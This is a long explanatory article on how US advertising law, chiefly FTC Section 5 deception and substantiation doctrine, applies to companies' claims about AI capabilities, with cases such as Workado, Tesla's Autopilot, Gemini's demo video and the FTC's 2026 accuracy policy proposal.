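# Advertising Law and AI Capability Claims: Rules, Enforcement and Legal Review

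## What advertising law asks of claims about AI products

Most countries have no special law on what companies say about artificial intelligence (AI), so general advertising law applies. It requires factual claims to be true and advertisers to have evidence for them before publishing. In the United States, the central rule is Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which prohibits "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in commerce. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces it.

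A capability claim is an express or implied statement about what an AI product can do, how well it does it, or when it will be able to. Consider three invented examples. One company advertises its transcription software as "97% accurate". Another announces that its assistant, which books business travel without supervision, is "available now". A third says its coding tool "fixes more bugs than" the market leader, which it names. Each claim implies more than it states. The 97% may come from clean studio recordings, while the customer wants to transcribe phone calls. "Available now" may be true for only two hundred testers. The comparison depends on which bugs were included, which version of the rival's tool was tested, and who ran the test.

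### The deception test

The FTC (1983) set out the American test for deception in a policy statement. The test is not specific to technology. The statement was a letter to Representative John Dingell, whose committee had asked how the agency understood its power, and it brought together for the first time the principles from the many deception cases the commissioners had already decided. Two commissioners dissented. The agency has kept to the test since. It has used the same framework for food advertising, and the FTC (2016) restated the test in nearly the same words in a later enforcement policy.

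An advertisement is deceptive if it contains a representation or omission that is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably in the circumstances and that is material, meaning it is likely to affect what they buy or do.

The words of an express claim settle its meaning. For an implied claim, the FTC works out the meaning from the whole document, how its phrases are placed together and the kind of transaction, and it sometimes wants outside evidence of how consumers read the advertisement. An omission counts when the missing information would have kept the claim from misleading. Leaving out a fact that customers would merely have liked to know is not enough. So the transcription company has no general duty to list its software's faults, but if it advertises "97% accurate" without saying that the figure holds only for studio recordings, the omission is a problem. The FTC has to find only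 that the advertisement was likely to mislead, not that it fooled a customer.

Advertisers are responsible only for how reasonable consumers understand their claims. In an example that the 1983 letter takes from an older case, a baker in Ohio can sell Danish pastry without deceiving anyone, even though a few people may believe that all Danish pastry comes from Denmark. But if an advertisement conveys two meanings to reasonable people and one of them is false, the seller is liable for the false one. A company that advertises a product as "available now" when it means "available to testers" therefore has little defense if ordinary readers thought they could sign up today.

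Reasonable people also skim, so the FTC judges an ad by its net impression, the overall message that a reasonable reader takes away. Accurate text further down may not correct a false headline, and fine print often fails for the same reason. The agency generally does not challenge puffery, which is praise so vague or exaggerated that ordinary consumers do not take it seriously, but sellers have misjudged what qualifies. One seller called a television antenna an "electronic miracle" and lost the argument that this was puffery, because the phrase appeared among grossly exaggerated claims and made them more believable.

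When a seller targets a particular group, the FTC also asks how a reasonable member of that group would respond. Its examples are terminally ill patients, who may be especially open to exaggerated promises of a cure, and doctors, whose training the agency considers when it judges a drug advertisement addressed to them. By the same logic, the owner of a small shop may read much more into a test score than a machine-learning engineer would.

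Materiality is rarely hard to establish for capability claims, so disputes tend to be over what the advertisement conveyed and whether that was true. The FTC presumes that express claims are material, reasoning that businesses do not pay to advertise things they think customers don't care about. It can also presume materiality for information about a product's central characteristics, including its purpose, its cost and whether it works. Where no presumption applies, one kind of evidence the agency accepts is a higher price for the product with the advertised feature than for a comparable one without it. If a company charges extra for the "AI" version of its software, its own pricing largely supplies that evidence.

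Intent is not one of the three elements. The transcription company's advertisement can be deceptive even if the founder and the engineer who supplied the 97% figure both sincerely believed it. The seller's intent and knowledge can still matter, because the FTC presumes that a reading is reasonable if the seller meant to convey it, and that a claim is material if the seller knew, or should have known, that it was false.

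The 1983 letter also gives the FTC a reason for restraint when a product is cheap, often bought and easy to judge. The FTC looks closely before it files a complaint about such a product, because a seller who lies about it loses repeat customers. AI products fit that description only in part. Someone who pays monthly for a chatbot soon finds out whether it writes decent letters. An editor who buys software to detect AI-written articles has a harder time judging it, because she doesn't know which articles a machine wrote.

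### False claims and unsubstantiated claims

A claim is false when the facts contradict it. It is unsubstantiated when the company made it without a reasonable basis, meaning adequate evidence at the time. An unsubstantiated claim violates Section 5 even if it later turns out to be right. The FTC alleged both faults in its action against Workado, which advertised its detector of AI-written text as 98 percent accurate, a figure the agency called "false, misleading, or non-substantiated".

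Showing that a claim lacked support is often easier than showing that it was false. Somebody has to test a product to show that it fails, but the FTC can show a lack of support by asking the company for its tests and finding that there are none. The FTC alleged that DoNotPay sold what it called a robot lawyer without checking its output against a human lawyer's. The rule also works reasonably well for a technology that changes every few months. A company that guesses what its model will be able to do by the spring lacks support for the claim when it publishes it, even if the guess turns out to be correct.

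### Sales to businesses

The FTC counts businesses as consumers when they are the buyers. Michael Atleson's *Unpacking Notable Details From FTC's 'AI Washing' Cases* (2025) examines four of the agency's then most recent cases over AI washing, which means overstating or inventing the role or ability of AI in a product or business. All four concerned products that companies sold to other organisations: security scanners, facial recognition, a website accessibility tool and Workado's detector. Atleson, who led the FTC's case over the scanners before moving to a law firm, adds that the agency has tended to focus on harm to small and medium-sized firms and to assume that big ones can protect themselves.

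Other lawyers differ in how confidently they apply the rule to claims made to businesses. Fleischaker (2026), in *"Operation AI Comply" 2 Years Later*, tells companies that the same standards apply even when the audience is a sophisticated business purchaser. Kestenbaum, in *FTC Files New AI Washing Case*, describes this as the FTC's position, particularly for transactions that affect small businesses. Kestenbaum's wording is safer, since a company that settles never asks a judge whether the agency was right about its authority. Even on Fleischaker's account, an expert audience can change the result under the same test, because its reasonable member knows more and may not take a slogan on a trade-fair banner as a promise about performance.

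### Who can act

Six kinds of enforcer can act on a misleading capability claim in the United States.

- The FTC investigates companies and brings cases under Section 5, and it often settles them through a consent order, in which the company accepts binding restrictions, usually without admitting fault.
- The National Advertising Division (NAD) of BBB National Programs, the advertising industry's voluntary review body, examines national advertising and publishes recommendations that do not have the force of law.
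- Competitors can sue for false advertising under a federal statute, the Lanham Act.
- Customers can sue under state consumer-protection law, alone or as a class.
- State attorneys general enforce their own states' consumer statutes, and the one in Texas settled with a healthcare AI company, Pieces Technologies, in September 2024.
- The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which protects investors, has pursued false statements about the use of AI since 2024, beginning with investment advisers.

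None of the six approves an AI advertisement before it appears. They all come in afterwards, if they come in at all.

### How the old rules came to cover AI

FTC staff published guidance on AI in 2020 and 2021, most of it about fairness, with a line telling companies not to overpromise what an algorithm could deliver. The first warning devoted to advertising was the FTC's *Keep your AI claims in check*, posted on 27 February 2023 (Crowell & Moring, *Everyone's Talking AI, Including the FTC*, 2023). Atleson wrote it while still a staff attorney in the agency's Division of Advertising Practices, and treated "artificial intelligence" as above all a fashionable marketing term. He asked advertisers whether they were exaggerating what the product could do or claiming something that no current technology could do, whether they could prove that it beat a product without AI, whether they knew its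 foreseeable risks, and whether it contained any AI at all. Using an AI tool during development does not count. He added that a company cannot excuse itself by calling the system a black box or by blaming the developer who supplied it.

Atleson's post restated the 1983 principles for a new market and created no new duty. As of December 2026, it is unconfirmed whether the FTC still hosts the post. The agency removed more than 300 posts in March 2025, after the change of administration, according to Gizmodo's *Trump's FTC Deletes Blogs Critical of Amazon and Microsoft*, and it had taken down further articles on AI by October, Common Dreams reported. Gizmodo does not name Atleson's 2023 warning among the deletions. The text survives in a copy republished by the European American Chamber of Commerce in New York. As Gizmodo's article points out, deleting a blog post does not change policy or undo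 settlements.

Cases followed the warning, and on 25 September 2024 the agency grouped five of them under the name Operation AI Comply. Lina Khan, then the FTC's chair, said in the announcement that there was "no AI exemption from the laws on the books". Four of the five were ordinary deception cases with AI in the sales pitch, three of them about online shops that would supposedly earn the buyer a fortune. Arnold & Porter judged in *FTC Unveils Expanded Crackdown on AI Abuses* (2024) that these four fitted squarely within the agency's tradition. In the fifth, the FTC accused Rytr, which sold an AI writing assistant, of giving its customers the means to produce fake reviews. Two Republican commissioners, Melissa Holyoak and Andrew Ferguson, voted against bringing the Rytr case, though they had voted for the other four.

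Ferguson now chairs the FTC, and the agency has largely followed the course that the split over Rytr suggested. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House told the FTC to review past investigations and orders and to seek changes to any that "unduly burden AI innovation". In December 2025 the Commission set the Rytr order aside, reasoning that a tool is not unlawful just because someone might use it to deceive. Cases over companies' claims about their own products continued. DiResta (2026), in *A Look at the FTC's Current Approach to AI Regulation*, calls this a "dual approach". The label is fair, though the policing of false claims is the part that has stayed consistent. Ferguson, as quoted by the lawyer Laura Kim, says the FTC should enforce existing law against conduct involving AI "no differently than when it does not".

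On 1 July 2026 the FTC proposed a policy statement on accuracy in AI systems. Under the proposal, a wrong answer from an AI system does not by itself break Section 5, but a company may deceive its customers if it misrepresents how likely wrong answers are, or if it designs the system to pursue undisclosed aims at the expense of the accuracy users reasonably expect. The FTC would accept disclosure as a remedy only if it is prominent enough to change what people expect, so a sentence in the terms of service would not be enough. On 27 August the FTC (2026) finalised orders against Cox Media Group and two smaller firms, which agreed to pay a combined $930,000. They had sold advertisers an "Active Listening" service that supposedly used AI to target people based on their overheard conversations. The FTC alleged that the service did not listen to conversations and that the firms were reselling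 email lists.

Counts of the cases depend on what the counter includes. Atleson found at least 13 between 2023 and August 2025 that alleged deceptive claims about AI or other automated tools. Fleischaker counts more than a dozen in 2025 alone and writes that scrutiny has intensified. Law firms that sell compliance advice have some reason to stress the danger. Even the higher count is small compared with the number of companies that now advertise AI products, and many of the cases concern get-rich schemes and small vendors.

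This leaves open why enforcers bring so few cases over claims that the law plainly covers, and what lawyers inside AI companies do in the meantime. Those lawyers are often the only people who read the copy with a legal duty in mind before the public sees it.

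## Which statements about AI count as factual claims

A lawyer reviewing a draft announcement has to decide which sentences need evidence. A claim like "resolves 80% of support tickets" plainly needs it, unlike a slogan such as "The future of work starts here." Most AI marketing falls between these examples. To classify a statement, American regulators and courts ask whether it is commercial speech, what a reasonable audience takes it to mean, and whether anyone could test that meaning.

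### Launch posts, system cards, papers and tweets

The First Amendment protects commercial speech less than political or scientific speech, and it does not protect false or misleading commercial speech. A company accused of deception therefore has a reason to argue that its statement was not advertising.

Commercial speech, at its core, is speech that proposes a transaction. Many company documents also do something else, and for those courts turn to *Bolger v. Youngs Drug Products* (1983), in which a condom maker wanted to mail out pamphlets about venereal disease. The Supreme Court held that the pamphlets were commercial speech, even though they also discussed public health, because they had the form of advertisements, they referred to a specific product, and the company had an economic motive for mailing them. No single one of these features would have been enough.

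A launch post for a new model easily meets that test, since it names the product and usually links to the price list. A benchmark table inside the post is part of the advertising. A system card, the technical document in which a developer describes a model's tests, risks and safeguards, is harder to classify. It concerns a specific product, and the developer profits if customers trust it, but it is written as a report and much of it consists of warnings. There is little case law on this question. If the company copies a sentence from the card onto a sales page, that sentence is advertising there, even if the card itself is not.

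Whether an executive's post counts as commercial speech depends more on the court. In *Kasky v. Nike* (2002), the California Supreme Court held by four votes to three that Nike's letters to newspapers and university presidents defending its factories could be commercial speech, because a seller was making factual statements about its own business to likely customers. A chief executive who posts about what the company's model can do fits that description. Courts outside California do not have to follow the decision.

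A company can be responsible for advertising claims it pays others to make. In January 2026, in *Roadget Business PTE. Ltd. v. PDD Holdings Inc.*, the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia considered a Lanham Act claim by the clothing seller Shein against the company behind its rival Temu. Shein alleged that Temu had given paid influencers captions to post about the two brands. Temu replied that it had published nothing itself and had only sent private guidelines to business partners. The judge rejected this argument, finding that the influencers' posts were advertisements and that Shein had alleged enough to attribute them to Temu.

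Seven months later, another judge of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia read the category of commercial speech narrowly in *Yangtze Memory Technologies, Inc. v. Micron Technology, Inc.* (2026). The Chinese chipmaker YMTC alleged that its American competitor Micron and a firm called DCI Group had run a campaign of disguised publicity against it, including a blog post and a report about spyware and "kill switches" in Chinese chips. The judge held that these were not commercial speech, mainly because they did not relate solely to the economic interests of speaker and audience. The law professor Rebecca Tushnet objected in her blog post *anti-Chinese memory chips blog & report weren't commercial speech* (2026) that this reasoning could shield any factual claim from scrutiny. Under the judge's approach, an AI developer that quietly paid for a report on the security risks of a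 competitor's models would have a good defense, since AI security is also a public controversy.

Research papers get the most protection. In *ONY v. Cornerstone Therapeutics* (2013), two companies sold competing drugs that help premature babies breathe. One commissioned a study of hospital records, and a peer-reviewed article based on it reported that fewer babies died on that company's drug. ONY, the other company, sued for false advertising, arguing that the article omitted important data and that the defendants had promoted its findings to customers. The federal appeals court in New York ruled against ONY. It held that authors are not liable under the Lanham Act for conclusions they draw from non-fraudulent data on a question scientists still dispute, as long as they describe the data and methods accurately. The defendants were also not liable for marketing that repeated the conclusions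 accurately.

A year later, the federal appeals court in New Orleans declined to extend that protection to a sales brochure. In *Eastman Chemical v. PlastiPure* (2014), a company had told customers in the brochure that a competitor's plastic released estrogen-like chemicals. Scientists disagreed about the underlying question, but the court treated the statement as an ordinary advertising claim because the brochure went to buyers and lacked the context of a full article.

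An AI developer can therefore publish a paper reporting that its model made more accurate diagnoses than a group of doctors, and quote that finding accurately in a press release, with fairly little legal risk from competitors. The risk is higher if the press release omits the test conditions. The ruling in *ONY* also relied on the article's review by an outside journal and its disclosure of methods and conflicts of interest, which many AI papers lack. A developer that posts a paper on its own site and keeps the test questions private has a weaker claim to the same treatment.

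### What the audience takes the statement to mean

Once a statement counts as advertising, its net impression matters more than its wording. Implied claims are the difficult cases. Bilal Sayyed, a former FTC official, explains in his *Comment of Bilal Sayyed on the Federal Trade Commission's Proposed Policy Statement* (2026) that the agency may rely on its own reading of an advertisement only where the implied claim is reasonably clear from the advertisement itself. Otherwise it needs outside evidence, such as a copy test, in which researchers show people the advertisement and ask what message they took from it.

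Under *Kraft v. FTC* (1992), a literally true ad can still imply a false factual claim. Kraft truthfully advertised that it used five ounces of milk in each of its cheese slices. Viewers could reasonably conclude that a slice also had the calcium of five ounces of milk, but processing removed about 30% of the calcium. The court held that the FTC could find this implied claim without a consumer survey. A true statement that an AI model passed the bar exam carries a similar risk if customers conclude that the model can handle a divorce case.

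Product names count as claims too, and they are unusually hard to qualify. A company can put a footnote under a headline, but a customer who hears the name from a salesman won't see one.

A demonstration in an advertisement is a factual claim. In *FTC v. Colgate-Palmolive* (1965), the Supreme Court considered a television commercial in which a razor and shaving cream seemed to shave sandpaper that was actually plexiglass with sand on it. Colgate argued that the cream could shave sandpaper, given enough soaking time. The Court held that the commercial was deceptive anyway, because viewers thought they were watching proof. It said an advertiser may show an actor eating mashed potato in place of ice cream, which would melt under the lights, as long as the scene is not offered as proof of the ice cream's quality.

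Google's December 2023 launch video for its Gemini model raised the same issue. Gemini appeared to chat aloud, in real time, about what a person was drawing. Google had actually given it still images and typed prompts, and the video's description mentioned only that Google had reduced the delays and shortened the answers. Under *Colgate-Palmolive*, it would not be enough that Gemini really produced the words, because viewers also thought the video proved that Gemini could hold a live conversation, which is a large part of what a voice assistant offers.

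A footnote can narrow a claim but cannot reverse it. Apple found this when it used the heading "Available Now" above AI features that were not all available.

### Testable claims and puffery

In Shein's case against Temu, the captions called Temu's clothes "cheaper and way better quality" than Shein's. The judge in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia described two kinds of puffery. One is praise that nobody can test, like "The Best Beer in America". The other is a boast that is technically provable but that no reasonable buyer would rely on, like the claim that a diet pill makes pounds "melt away in the blink of an eye".

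The judge easily treated "cheaper" as a factual claim, since anyone can compare prices. He called "way better quality" "a closer call", because courts usually treat "better" as puffery. Here, though, the captions named a competitor and a particular characteristic that shoppers care about, and they put the quality claim next to a checkable claim about price. The influencers wore the clothes in their photographs, so a reader could suppose that they had tried both brands. There are also only so many ways for one cheap garment to be better than another. The judge therefore let the claim go forward. Because he was ruling on a motion to dismiss, he had to draw inferences in Shein's favor, and he did not find that the captions were false.

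Only the last of those reasons transfers poorly to AI. A shirt is better if it lasts longer and the cloth is good. But one language model may be better than another at French, worse at arithmetic and slower at both, so "way better than" a named chatbot is vague unless the advertiser says in what respect. "Writes way more reliable Python than" the same chatbot is much closer to Temu's caption, and even closer if a benchmark chart appears beside it.

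Courts have similar trouble with "safe." In *Deadly automatic litterbox might be falsely advertised as "safe"* (2026), about a self-cleaning litterbox that killed a cat, Tushnet notes that the word is general enough to be puffery, but that courts sometimes treat it as testable because safety matters so much. The litterbox company also claimed specifically that the box never fully closed and so could not trap a pet. AI companies often call their products safe. Utah, Texas and Arkansas have sued Snap for describing its My AI chatbot as "safe and age-appropriate" when, according to their complaints, it offered advice on hiding alcohol from parents (Moriarty, *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction*, 2026). "Age-appropriate" helps the states a good deal because it makes clearer who is supposed to be safe and from what.

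### Forecasts, "PhD-level" and warnings of danger

A company's prediction about its own product implies that the company believes it and has some basis for it. Both are facts about the present, even though nobody can check the forecast itself on the day of publication. The FTC generally leaves honestly stated opinions alone. DoNotPay said that it would "replace the $200-billion-dollar legal industry" with AI, and the FTC quoted the line in its case, though the charge concerned what the existing service could do. A general prediction such as "AI will change law forever" would have been safe, but "Our product will do your contracts by March" implies that the company has a development plan, which someone can ask to see.

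"PhD-level" can be a factual claim or puffery. When OpenAI introduced its o1 model in September 2024, it wrote that o1 exceeded human PhD-level accuracy on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. That claim is testable because people with doctorates had taken the same test and their scores were public. In August 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, compared using GPT-5 to talking with a PhD-level expert in any subject. That comparison describes a feeling, and OpenAI could plausibly call it puffery. Sayyed classes the similar slogan "Like an expert in your pocket" as puffery, but treats a claim that a product "replaces a lawyer" as express and falsifiable. This distinction seems right, since the second claim names a specific job and a buyer may dismiss a lawyer because of it.

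Warnings about the dangers of AI can also work as advertising. OpenAI withheld the full version of its text generator GPT-2 in February 2019, citing the risk of misuse, and released it that November. Critics said the warning was good publicity. They may have been right, but an economic motive is only one of the *Bolger* features, and an essay about the dangers of AI usually proposes no sale. Most such warnings are opinions on a matter of public concern.

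A warning about AI can be a factual claim if it states something measurable. A company that says its model can break into bank networks unaided is making a claim about capability, however alarmed the tone. If the company uses that statement to sell security software to banks, it is an advertising claim like any other. Regulators are still more likely to pursue a company that calls a harmful product safe than one that exaggerates its product's dangers, because customers who rely on a false assurance of safety can get hurt.

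### Tesla's "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving"

The longest fight over an AI product's name concerns Tesla's driver-assistance systems, which can steer, brake and change lanes but need a human to watch the road. Tesla has sold Autopilot under that name since 2014 and introduced "Full Self-Driving Capability" in 2016. In a promotional video that year, Tesla told viewers that the person in the driver's seat was there only for legal reasons. A Tesla engineer later testified that the car had followed a route mapped in advance and that the video was not meant to show what customers could buy at the time.

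The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) licenses carmakers and dealers in the state, so it can suspend a license for misleading advertising. It objected to Tesla's use of the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving", and to a sentence on Tesla's website about trips "with no action required by the person in the driver's seat". Press reports date the DMV's first accusations to July 2022, while the DMV dates its filing to November 2023.

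Tesla's website also carried a disclaimer that the features needed active supervision and did not make the car autonomous. The DMV argued that this disclaimer contradicted the names and did not cure them. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Tesla's response to the DMV's false-advertising allegations* (2023), Tesla also argued in its defense that the DMV had known about both names for years and had implicitly approved them by doing nothing, and that the case violated its right to free speech.

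An administrative law judge heard the case over five days in July 2025 and sided with the DMV that November, proposing to suspend Tesla's manufacturing and dealer licenses for 30 days each. On 16 December the DMV accepted the findings but permanently stayed the manufacturing suspension and gave Tesla 60 days to address its use of "Autopilot" before the dealer suspension took effect (California DMV, *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law*, 2025). Tesla had already renamed the other product "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)". It then stopped using "Autopilot" to market cars in California, and on 17 February 2026 the DMV confirmed that neither license would be suspended (California DMV, *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension*).

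Tesla then sued, asking a Los Angeles court to vacate the order, which the company said "wrongfully and baselessly" labeled it a false advertiser (Konnath, 2026, *Tesla Says Calif. DMV 'Baselessly' Called It A False Advertiser*). The finding may matter more to Tesla than the penalty did. Electrek quotes the ruling as calling Tesla's marketing "unambiguously false and counterfactual". It points out that people suing over crashes can use those words, and that Tesla's value to investors depends on self-driving.

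Investors who sued over similar statements were less successful than the DMV. In September 2024, a federal judge in San Francisco dismissed a shareholder complaint that Tesla and Elon Musk had exaggerated the abilities and safety of the same systems. She ruled that some of the statements were protected forecasts and that the shareholders had not adequately alleged that the rest were knowingly false.

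The DMV and shareholder results are compatible. Securities law protects many forward-looking statements that come with proper warnings, and it requires shareholders to show that the speaker knew a statement was false or was reckless about whether it was true. The DMV did not have to show either, and it relied on names that described the car a customer was buying that day, while the shareholders relied partly on Musk's statements about his plans. Buyers of the cars have got further than the shareholders. In August 2025, another judge of the same San Francisco court let Californians who had paid for Full Self-Driving sue as a class.

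### The FTC's proposal on accuracy

In July 2026 the FTC proposed to find the same implied claim in the marketing of nearly the whole AI industry. Its *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) starts from the premise that AI companies have told the public, "explicitly and implicitly", that their systems aim for the best output that technology and resources allow. A company that secretly steers its model toward another goal would then be contradicting that claim.

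The FTC's evidence for the implied claim includes slogans from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, such as "Meet your thinking partner" and "truth-seeking AI companion". The agency also cites what it calls the "inherent value proposition" of AI as a tool for solving problems.

The proposal stems from a December 2025 executive order that told the FTC to explain when state laws requiring changes to the "truthful outputs" of AI models conflict with Section 5. The order's main target was a Colorado law against algorithmic discrimination, which the state replaced in May 2026. Most of the FTC's examples of hidden aims are left-wing, but Moriarty, who once advised Lina Khan at the FTC, notes that the legal theory concerns what companies say about their models. Under that theory, a slanted answer is not deceptive in itself, and a company could build a chatbot with any politics it liked as long as it did not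 misrepresent them.

Sayyed accepts much of the proposal, including its treatment of fine print, but thinks the FTC has assumed the central claim without establishing it. He argues that most of the slogans are puffery and that they come from different companies selling different things. The agency cites a report that users accept AI answers unchecked more than 90% of the time. That suggests people rely on the answers, but it is weak evidence of what they think the developer trained the model to do. The FTC concedes that these systems pursue several objectives at once and that consumers often expect this.

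This is the most serious objection, though the FTC could meet it by surveying each company's customers. Some slogans also make more specific claims than others. "Thinking partner" means almost nothing, but "truth-seeking" describes how a company says its product behaves. If internal documents showed that the company had instructed the model to slant its answers, the FTC could compare those instructions with the slogan.

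Moriarty argues that reading an implied promise of unbiased output into every chatbot comes close to a theory the FTC has rejected. In its 1984 *International Harvester* decision, about tractors that could spray hot fuel, the agency refused to hold that merely offering a product implies that it is reasonably safe, because the concept of deception would then have almost no limits. Moriarty also suggests that the chatbot theory could extend to other promises, since users might as reasonably expect a chatbot to recommend products without favoring advertisers, or its developer to have obtained the training data lawfully.

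Others doubt that "accuracy" can be relied on in this way. The law firm ZwillGen, in *Truth Isn't a Factory Setting* (2026), argues that the FTC misunderstands both how developers build these systems and what "accuracy" means. Sayyed's example is marriage advice, where there is no single best answer for a model to depart from.

The constitutional objection to the FTC's AI policy proposal is that choosing what a model says is a form of editing. Keith Fentonmiller makes this argument in Techdirt's *The FTC's National Nanny Returns* (2026) and recalls that in 2004 the FTC declined to pursue Fox News over its slogan "Fair and Balanced" because the agency's chairman thought the public should judge news content. The ACLU (2026), however, takes the view that some uses of AI models are protected speech or editorial activity and others are not. Sayyed adds that the FTC exempts undisclosed safety refusals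 but condemns undisclosed "equity" goals, although both frustrate the user in the same way. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, wants the agency to drop the proposal (Noble and Tsukayama, 2026, *EFF Joins Call for FTC to Drop Its Disastrous AI Policy Proposal*), as do the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law (2026) and eight other organizations.

The two sitting commissioners voted for the proposal, and the FTC took comments until 31 July. It had published no final version by early December 2026. Frankfurt Kurnit's *FTC Seeks Comment on AI Accuracy Policy Statement* (2026) points out that even a final version would not be a rule and would create no new obligations. The agency would still have to bring a case under Section 5 and prove that the company's own marketing made the promise.

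### Six sample sentences

The sentences below are invented. The classifications are for American law and assume an audience of ordinary customers.

| Sentence and setting | Likely classification |
|---|---|
| "The most magical assistant ever made", on a billboard | Puffery. Nobody can test "magical", and few people would buy because of it. |
| "Answers 94% of customer emails without human help", on a product page | Express factual claim. Readers will also assume that the figure applies to emails like theirs. |
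| "PhD-level answers", in an app store listing | Unclear alone. Beside a chart of exam scores, or in an app that gives medical advice, it becomes a factual claim. |
| "Will replace your bookkeeper by next spring", in a sales email | Forecast that implies a present factual basis, such as test results and a realistic schedule. |
| "Way fewer coding errors than" a named competitor, in a paid influencer's post | Factual claim, attributable to the company that paid for the post. |
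| "I worry that models like ours could help criminals", in a chief executive's essay | Opinion, and probably not commercial speech. If the sales team quotes it to security buyers as evidence of what the model can do, it may imply a factual claim. |

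## What evidence a company must hold before it makes a claim

The rule that advertisers need evidence before they make a claim comes from a case about a sunburn treatment. Pfizer advertised that its product Un-Burn would anesthetize the nerves in sunburned skin. The FTC filed a complaint arguing that Pfizer had no scientific support for this claim, according to Quimbee's summary of *In re Pfizer, Inc.*

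A July 1972 FTC ruling established that even a true claim violates Section 5 if the seller has no "reasonable basis" for it. The commissioners reasoned that buyers cannot test a sunburn remedy before paying for it, and that it is unfair to make them "enter into an economic gamble" to find out whether it works (BBB National Programs, *Pivotal Moments for Ad Law in the 70s*, 2021). Hobbs, a lawyer on the FTC chairman's staff who helped draft the opinion, recalls that it relied on the agency's little-used power over unfair practices. The opinion also set out a sliding scale, so that the evidence a seller needs depends on costs and benefits.

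In 1984 the FTC restated the doctrine in a policy statement and added a second justification, based on deception. An objective claim implies that the seller has good grounds for it, and buyers would rely on it less if they knew the seller had none. An unsupported claim therefore misleads them about the evidence, even if the product turns out to be fine.

Some advertisements also state or imply how much evidence supports a claim, and the company must then hold at least that much. A claim that tests or studies prove something, for example, is called an establishment claim. A figure like "98.3% accurate" probably implies that somebody ran a test, because people rarely give such a precise figure without measuring.

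### The six Pfizer factors

If the advertisement gives no such hint, the FTC decides what a reasonable basis is by weighing six factors, which lawyers call the Pfizer factors. For example, suppose the invented company that advertises its transcription software as "97% accurate" sells it both to podcasters and to hospitals, where doctors dictate their notes.

1. The type of claim. "97% accurate" is specific, so the company needs a measurement that comes out at 97%. Testimonials from happy customers won't do. Claims about health and safety call for stronger evidence than claims about convenience.
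2. The product. A bad transcript can still read smoothly, and a buyer has to replay the recording to find the errors. That makes the seller's figure more important than it would be for, say, a desk lamp.
3. The consequences of a false claim. A podcaster who trusts the figure may publish an embarrassing caption. A hospital may record a dose of fifty milligrams as fifteen.
4. The benefits of a truthful claim. An honest figure helps buyers choose, and a deaf listener may care about it a great deal. If the FTC demanded very expensive proof, some honest sellers would say nothing.
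5. The cost of developing the evidence. The company can collect a few hundred typical recordings, pay people to transcribe them and compare the results. This is cheap next to a drug trial, so the company has little excuse for skipping it.
6. The amount of evidence that experts in the field consider reasonable. Machine-learning researchers would expect the company to test on recordings that the model did not see in training, and to use enough of them that a few odd cases don't change the result.

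The policy statement assigns no weights to the factors. A modest test on ordinary interviews would probably be enough for the podcasters. For the hospitals, the company should test on dictated notes that contain drug names and come from many doctors, and count dangerous errors separately. Claims about medicine itself need even stronger evidence, and the law firm Davis+Gilbert notes that claims about disease can require clinical testing on people.

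### Why the evidence must come first

If evidence gathered after a claim is made were always good enough, a company could advertise first and test only when somebody complained. Most companies would never get a complaint, and their customers would find out at their own expense whether the claims were true. The seller can usually run one test for far less than thousands of buyers would lose by finding out separately.

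The FTC may consider evidence gathered after a claim was made when it decides whether to file a complaint, whether a gap in the company's earlier tests made any practical difference, and how broad an order should be. Under its policy statement, a complaint is "often inappropriate" if later evidence proves the claim true. A company that makes a claim without enough evidence and turns out to be right has therefore still broken the law, but it will probably escape a case. If the claim turns out to be wrong, the company will have no support for it, because the FTC will not wait while the company produces the missing evidence.

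A June test of a new version of an AI model gives the FTC little information about the version that customers bought in January, and the company may no longer be able to run the old one.

The FTC asks for the evidence privately. In the early years of the substantiation doctrine, it sent publicized demands to many firms in an industry at once, but it concluded that these "rounds" cost a lot and achieved little. Since 1984 it has written to individual companies, and it can issue a formal demand if a letter doesn't work. It rarely announces ongoing investigations, so the public seldom learns which AI companies have had to show their tests.

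### What "competent and reliable" means

FTC orders usually require "competent and reliable" evidence. The FTC's August 2025 *Decision and Order* against Workado, the seller of the AI-text detector, has one of the most detailed definitions of that standard for AI. Qualified people must have produced and evaluated the evidence objectively, using methods that their profession generally accepts as accurate. Both tests and expert analysis can count. Workado must have scientific evidence where the relevant professionals would expect it.

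The evidence must also be sufficient in "quality, quantity, and timeliness". Workado has to judge it in light of everything else that is known, so it cannot rely on one good result out of five and ignore the rest. It must have the evidence when it first makes a claim and each time it repeats the claim.

The order also requires Workado to keep records, including the test data and their source, the reasons for thinking the data suit the expected uses, and the steps taken to keep test examples from overlapping with training examples. Workado must also keep tests and customer complaints that contradict its claims. The order binds only Workado, but another company's lawyer could use this list as a fair guide to what FTC staff would ask for.

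Two privacy and digital-rights groups, the Electronic Privacy Information Center and the Center for AI and Digital Policy, asked the FTC to require independent testing of Workado's tools. The agency declined, saying that substantiation can include independent testing but that the order was already adequate. Companies therefore remain free to choose their own test sets, and Workado had chosen the wrong one.

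The FTC's *Workado, LLC, f/k/a Content at Scale AI; Analysis of Proposed Consent Order* (2025) described a duty to post a statement of the supporting evidence on the product's web page within a day of making a claim. The final order omits this duty, though a stray cross-reference to it remains, so the company does not have to show the public its evidence.

### Workado: a test on the wrong kind of text

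Workado advertised that its detector could tell "with 98.3% accuracy" whether a person or an AI system had written a text. The company charged $49 a month for unlimited use and aimed the product at marketers, students and other writers. According to the FTC's *Complaint*, two students in Norway had developed the detector's model for an undergraduate thesis and put it online, free to use.

The students trained the model on summaries of research papers, half written by people and half by ChatGPT. On Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, they report 98.2% accuracy on such summaries. Workado took a figure like this and applied it to the blog posts and marketing copy that its customers mostly submitted. It also told customers that the detector was trained on blog posts and Wikipedia entries, and that it worked on text from Claude, Bard and GPT-4. The FTC alleged that the students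 had used none of this material to train the model.

Workado could have found the problem without running a test, because the students had also tried the model on non-academic text and published the results. The model's best accuracy on a mix of human and AI writing was 74.5%, and it recognized only 53.2% of the AI-written texts. Workado settled without admitting or denying the allegations.

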